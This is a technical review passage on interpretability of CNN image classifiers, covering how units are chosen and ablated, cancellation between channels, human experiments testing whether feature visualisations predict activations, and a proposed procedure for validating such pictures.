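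To trace a class decision, an investigator must first choose which of a layer's units to examine. Picking the most active ones is unreliable because a unit's contribution also depends on its class weight. A channel with an activation of 5 and a class weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the logit, less than half as much as the earlier channel with an activation of 0.8. Where no ReLU follows, a negative activation can also support a class if the weight is negative. For example, an activation of −2 with a weight of −0.5 adds 1 to the logit.

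On this basis, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, criticise earlier naming methods, which assume that a larger activation means the concept is more strongly present. They instead train a linear map from a layer's activations to the space in which CLIP compares images with text. Training pulls the mapped activations towards both the input image and the network's predicted label. A unit's direction in this space can then be compared with any word to measure their similarity.

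To test the method, they picked the five units most closely related to each ImageNet class, set them to zero or doubled them, and measured the change in accuracy. ResNet-50 starts at 80.14 per cent, and the table gives changes in percentage points:

| Method of choosing | Units set to zero | Units doubled | Sparse features set to zero | Sparse features doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | −8.98 | +2.27 | −11.98 | +4.34 |
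| CLIP-Dissect | −12.31 | +3.05 | −7.30 | +2.27 |
| MICLIP | −17.24 | +5.32 | −10.99 | +3.89 |
| MICLIP trained on predicted labels only | −17.98 | +5.71 | −11.17 | +4.05 |

The criticism holds up well for single units. Removing the units MICLIP chooses does almost twice as much damage as removing the most active ones, and doubling them helps more than twice as much. But for ResNet-50's sparse features, choosing by activation works slightly better than MICLIP. Large activations therefore seem to be a worse guide to single units than to sparse features, at least in this network.

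In the last row, training on predicted labels alone gives slightly better results than the full method, so most of the advantage probably comes from learning which activations go with which output. The test also measures class accuracy, so it favours a method trained this way. Multiplying each activation by its gradient would be a more demanding comparison than activation alone, because it estimates the activation's contribution to a logit without any training.

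Another test used CLIP itself and texture categories not used in training. Removing the units MICLIP identified lowered accuracy by only 0.91 points, compared with 5.18 points for those identified by a version trained on input images alone. A map that finds the units behind known classes may therefore be less useful for attributes outside the class list.

### Interference between channels

Contributions can also cancel, so a list of the largest positive ones may misrepresent a decision. If channels with positive weights add 9 to a logit and channels with negative weights subtract 6, the net change of 3 depends as much on the subtraction as on the addition. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, tries to show this cancellation in pictures.

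The method makes a picture for each channel by passing the channel's activations for a photograph backwards through the network's gradients to the pixels. Between stages, small corrections rescale each map and add a constant. Shu trains only these corrections, so that a weighted sum of the channel pictures reproduces the photograph. Each picture shows what one photograph contributes to a channel, whereas activation maximisation shows what the channel responds to in general.

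In four convolutional networks, the pictures for single late channels showed the whole scene. Shu then added up the pictures using the class weights. The sum for positive weights and the sum for negative weights each contained both object and background, but the total was concentrated on the object. The explanation is to write each channel's picture as

V(i) = C(i) B + δ(i),

where B is a pattern common to all channels, C(i) is its strength in channel i and δ(i) is what remains. The class picture is then

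B Σ w(i) C(i) + Σ w(i) δ(i).

If the first sum is close to zero, the scene common to the channels nearly disappears. Suppose two channels have brightness (1, 1.2) and (1, 0.8), where the first value is for the background and the second is for the bird. With class weights of 1 and −1, the weighted total is (0, 0.4), so only the bird remains.

The common pattern accounted for 95.9 per cent of the pictures' energy in ResNet-50 on photographs of pets, and 77.4 per cent in ConvNeXt-Base on birds. How much of the scene each channel seems to contain depends partly on the training objective. Shu samples eight channels at each training step, which probably rewards even small groups for reproducing the whole scene. The corrections have no spatial pattern, so they can't produce the scene on their own, but they can favour the content channels share over their differences. In a control experiment, a weak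 penalty on spread-out pictures made them more concentrated with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Shu also found no comparable concentration on the object in a vision transformer.

An ablation gives more direct evidence. Shu ranked channels by how much of the energy in each channel's picture lay on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70 per cent of the channels and measured the probability of "Birman" on other photographs of the breed. The probability was 0.61 when the channels with the most energy on the tail were removed first, 0.88 when those with the least were removed first, and 0.83 when the order was random. The pictures therefore contain some information about which channels matter, though this test covers only one region of one cat.

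Even in the random case, the network remained confident with fewer than a third of its channels in that layer. In ConvNeXt-Base, keeping only a well-chosen tenth of the last layer's channels reduced accuracy by 0.39 to 1.54 percentage points on four test sets. But Shu trained a new linear classifier on the remaining channels each time, so the small drop shows that the removed channels contain little extra information about the classes. It does not show how much the original classifier uses them.

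### Whether a few readable circuits represent the network

Researchers publish the circuits they managed to interpret, so the curve, car and dog-head circuits could be exceptions in a network that otherwise works in ways nobody can describe. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that nobody understood any non-trivial neural network. He estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. Coverage must therefore be much lower in the later layers, which are closest to the class decision.

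*Curve Detectors* reports that its researchers expected to spend a week studying the curve family but spent months on it. Even then, they missed curve features that the sparse dictionary in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task, so selectivity doesn't identify the circuits that matter.

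The account of the curve detectors may still be right. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about small circuits are valuable because they are easy to refute, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The weak point is generalising from a few successes to the whole network.

Two measurements would test that step. The first is the share of randomly drawn units that can be explained, where an explanation counts only if it predicts the unit's responses to new images. If 40 out of 50 units passed, the share among all units would probably lie between two thirds and nine tenths. The second is how much of a class decision the explained units account for. At the last layer, this only requires adding up their contributions to the difference between two logits. If that difference is 4 and the explained units contribute 1, three quarters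 of the decision is still unexplained, even if the pictures of those units are clear.

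## Testing whether the pictures can be trusted

A synthesised image may look meaningful without showing how the unit behaves. Two tests can help establish whether to trust it. In the first, people who have seen the image predict how the unit will respond to photographs. The second needs no human judges and compares how the network processes the image with how it processes photographs.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

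In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict the activations of InceptionV1's channels. In the main version, a participant saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it least. These were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The participant then chose which of two new ImageNet photographs also activated the channel strongly.

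| Participants | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| 23 | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| 23 | One strong | 64% | 73% |

Participants were close to chance without any reference images, so the synthetic images help. Photographs help more, and people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on channels that look easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but with ten participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

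The test images are photographs, which may give photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images, which is reasonable for a classifier of photographs. A more serious problem is that a participant can be right for the wrong reason. If dogs and tennis balls always appear together in the photographs, someone who thinks the channel detects dogs will choose correctly even if it detects tennis balls.

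### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which that mistake would matter. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel, and in each copy they covered a square 90 pixels wide with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel detects the ball should choose the copy in which the ball is still visible.

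Each of five groups had 50 online participants. Those given synthetic reference images were right 67 per cent of the time, and those given no references were right 60 per cent of the time. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and partly blurred photographs all gave 66 or 67 per cent. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63 per cent. Even if synthetic images isolate the causes of a response, they gave participants no measurable advantage over photographs.

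The task may not be sensitive enough to detect such an advantage. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that mattered most to the channel, which should have made the cause easy to identify, yet they helped no more than the others. The square also covers about a sixth of a 224-pixel image, so it could easily hide both a dog's eye and its snout. Even two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

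### Larger networks and weaker responses

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for 767 units in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images. When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

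Synthetic references did worse than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on. They did not try them on the vision transformers. The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, probably because its gradients contain less of the noise that optimisation has to suppress.

The most discouraging result came when the researchers made the test slightly harder. The test photographs had originally come from the very top and bottom of each unit's range of responses. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers instead took the strongly activating photographs from around the 99th percentile, which is still stronger than about 99% of responses. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The synthetic images therefore helped people predict little beyond a unit's most extreme responses.

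The researchers considered whether photographs that activate the unit more weakly might reflect a different function, and argued that they do not, because the activations have a smooth distribution with a single peak. This evidence is weak, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars could have the same kind of distribution if both produce responses of every strength.

### Answers by elimination

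Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about it. Participants' accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Participants could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references without understanding what the unit detects.

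This matters for comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 and reverses the order. But dividing each gain by the largest possible gain over the baseline gives 23/40 = 57.5 per cent and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9 per cent, practically a tie. Neither ranking is secure, because the order depends on how one corrects for elimination. Colin's earlier comparison of channels with dictionary entries also used a two-choice task, although two of its three experiments made elimination harder.

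Borowski and colleagues also found that photographs had an advantage over synthetic images when participants saw no weakly activating references, so elimination doesn't fully explain the advantage.

For a fairer comparison, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where a feature is active. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and one on the most active spot scores 100. The study tested sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. A standard transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four newer models of similar size scored between 71 and 80, and a model's accuracy on other tasks did not predict its score. People were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score, so confidence is not a reliable sign that people understand a feature.

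Participants saw nine photographs, maps of where the feature was active, and a synthetic image made with MACO, all at once. The study therefore can't show what the synthetic image contributed.

### Automated tests and newer pictures

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take over 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars, according to an estimate in the 2023 study. Zimmermann and colleagues later replaced the participants with an automatic measure of how similar two images look. Colin and colleagues report that the measure's scores correlate with human results, and that most differences between networks come from a minority of very uninterpretable units.

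*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also scores how clear and how polysemantic a unit's example images appear, and checks these scores against human judgements. It reports large differences between common networks, while the 2023 study found small ones. The two results need not conflict, because a unit's example images can look clear and still be a poor guide to how it responds to other photographs.

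*VITAL* (2025) introduces a method for synthesising images and reports that the 58 participants in its study found the results more understandable than MACO's. In one part of the study, participants saw each image with a class name and rated the image from 1 to 5. Such a rating shows that an image fits a label the viewer already knows, but not that the image would help anyone predict what a unit responds to when its label is unknown.

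On present evidence, synthetic images help people predict extreme responses, but photographs help more, and neither helps much with moderate ones. The main prediction experiments used the 2017 method, so newer methods could do better. A study of those methods would need the harder test photographs and a control for elimination.

### Comparing how the network processes pictures and photographs

A picture could fail to help people simply because they can't read it, so Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024) tested the pictures without human judges. If an image optimised for the class "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

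They optimised images for InceptionV1's output units, because everyone knows which class each of those should detect. In every layer, they compared the activations for two images by rank correlation, which measures whether the same units are relatively active in both. They then placed the result on a scale:

score = (r(picture) − r(different)) / (r(same) − r(different)),

where r(picture) is the correlation between the optimised image and photographs of its class, r(same) is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r(different) is the correlation between photographs of different classes. With invented values of 0.24, 0.60 and 0.20, the score is 0.04/0.40 = 0.1. A score of 1 means that the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of unrelated things do.

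The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In most layers, then, an optimised image of a cat is about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza is. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Differences in the earliest layers are harmless, since an optimised image may have odd colours and textures. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying because units there respond to parts of objects. But even a good optimised image may score below 1, because photographs of cats also have sofas and carpets in common, and an image that isolates what activates the cat unit should leave these out. A fairer score would weight each unit by its contribution to the cat logit. If that score were still near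 0, the optimised image would be raising the logit through different units than photographs do.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What the extremes of a function can guarantee

The same paper examines what a picture could establish even if the optimiser worked perfectly. Let f be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, on images whose pixels also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an investigator has the images with the lowest and highest activations, knows those two values, f_min and f_max, and can use any rule to predict f(x) for every other image x.

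Predicting that a unit's activation is the midpoint of its range, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image requires no pictures and is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error even with the pictures. For any unit, another possible unit has the same two extreme images and values, so a rule that relies on these predicts the same for both units and is wrong about one of them by at least half the range.

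An image with a single pixel x is enough to show why. Take two small networks:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a visualisation could return the same two images for each. At x = 0.5, one outputs 0 and the other 1. Any prediction based on the images alone is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions, and nobody can tell from them which extreme the activation is closer to. Each function reaches one of its extremes at several points, but giving the flat parts a slight slope would remove these ties and leave the argument almost unchanged.

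Restricting the class of functions helps only if it leaves fewer functions that fit the two extremes:

| What the investigator knows about f | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that f is a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| f never decreases as any pixel gets brighter | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| f is convex (it never rises above the straight line between two of its points) | An error of at least a quarter of the range remains possible |
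| f has a known maximum slope | Useful predictions only if that slope is small |
| f is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | Exact predictions in some cases, nothing better than the midpoint in others |
| f is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Exact predictions |

In the example, the average slope between the extremes is 1, but f₁ and f₂ both reach a slope of 2. If the investigator knew that the slope never exceeds 1, only the straight line f(x) = x would fit, and every prediction would be exact.

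The table lists weighted sums of several pixels as unpredictable because only the pixel values are limited. When the norm of the image is limited, activation maximisation returns a copy of a linear unit's weights. With limits only on pixel values, different functions can share the same maximising and minimising images. For two pixels, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), yet they give 1 and 0 at (1, 1). Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make such functions predictable, so the choice of constraint affects what we can learn from an image as well as how it looks.

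These worst-case results show that an investigator can't rely on the extremes alone, but they don't show that the extremes usually mislead. Training might rarely produce units like f₁ and f₂, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does, so the results are compatible with people scoring above chance in the experiments. The results also apply to a handful of strongly activating photographs, so they give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

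Testing predictions on randomly chosen photographs avoids the problem because it needs no assumption about the function. If an explanation correctly predicts whether a unit is active for 270 of 300 new photographs, its accuracy on photographs of that kind is probably between 86 and 93 per cent. This range does not apply to unusual images, but no number of optimised pictures can provide a similar guarantee.

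### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who use activation maximisation can reply that they never meant the pictures to be used alone. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that *Feature Visualization* itself says the method will never give a fully satisfactory understanding without other tools. The case for the curve detectors, for example, would be strong even without the optimised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples.

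This reply holds for the curve detectors but not for a dictionary entry whose only evidence is a picture. Neither the reply nor the experiments settle whether synthetic images suggest better hypotheses than photographs do, because participants in the 2021 study spent only 4 to 9 seconds on each answer, while a researcher may study a unit for weeks. More time may not be enough, though, since experts studied the pictures of unit 4e:55 for years before one of them proposed a V shape.

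### An acceptance procedure

Testing every unit this way would take too much work, so investigators should test the units on which a conclusion depends, plus a random sample of the others. They should write down the proposed attribute and the pass marks before collecting any responses.

1. **Held-out prediction.** Select pairs of new photographs from the whole range of activations, and ask people which photograph in each pair activates the unit more. One group sees the optimised picture and another doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

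   P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation).

In the experiment with partly covered photographs, the gain for synthetic images was 7 percentage points (67 − 60). The gain should be clearly above zero after allowing for sampling error. Leaving out weakly activating references makes it harder to succeed by elimination.

2. **Comparison with dataset examples.** A third group sees strongly activating photographs, and a fourth sees both the photographs and the picture. If the fourth group does no better than the third, the picture adds nothing measurable, and the photographs should serve as the evidence.

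3. **Randomised-weight control.** Replace the network's weights with random ones, optimise an image for the same unit with the same settings, and let another group use it to predict the trained unit. If this image helps as much as the real one, the gain doesn't come from anything the network learned. People may ignore an image that looks like noise, so a picture of a different unit from the trained network is a useful second control.

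4. **Causal test.** To support a claim about what the unit responds to, add the attribute to some photographs, remove it from others, and check that the activation changes as predicted. To support a claim about how the network uses the unit, ablate the unit and check the class logits. If the logits don't change, the entry should make no claim about the class decision.
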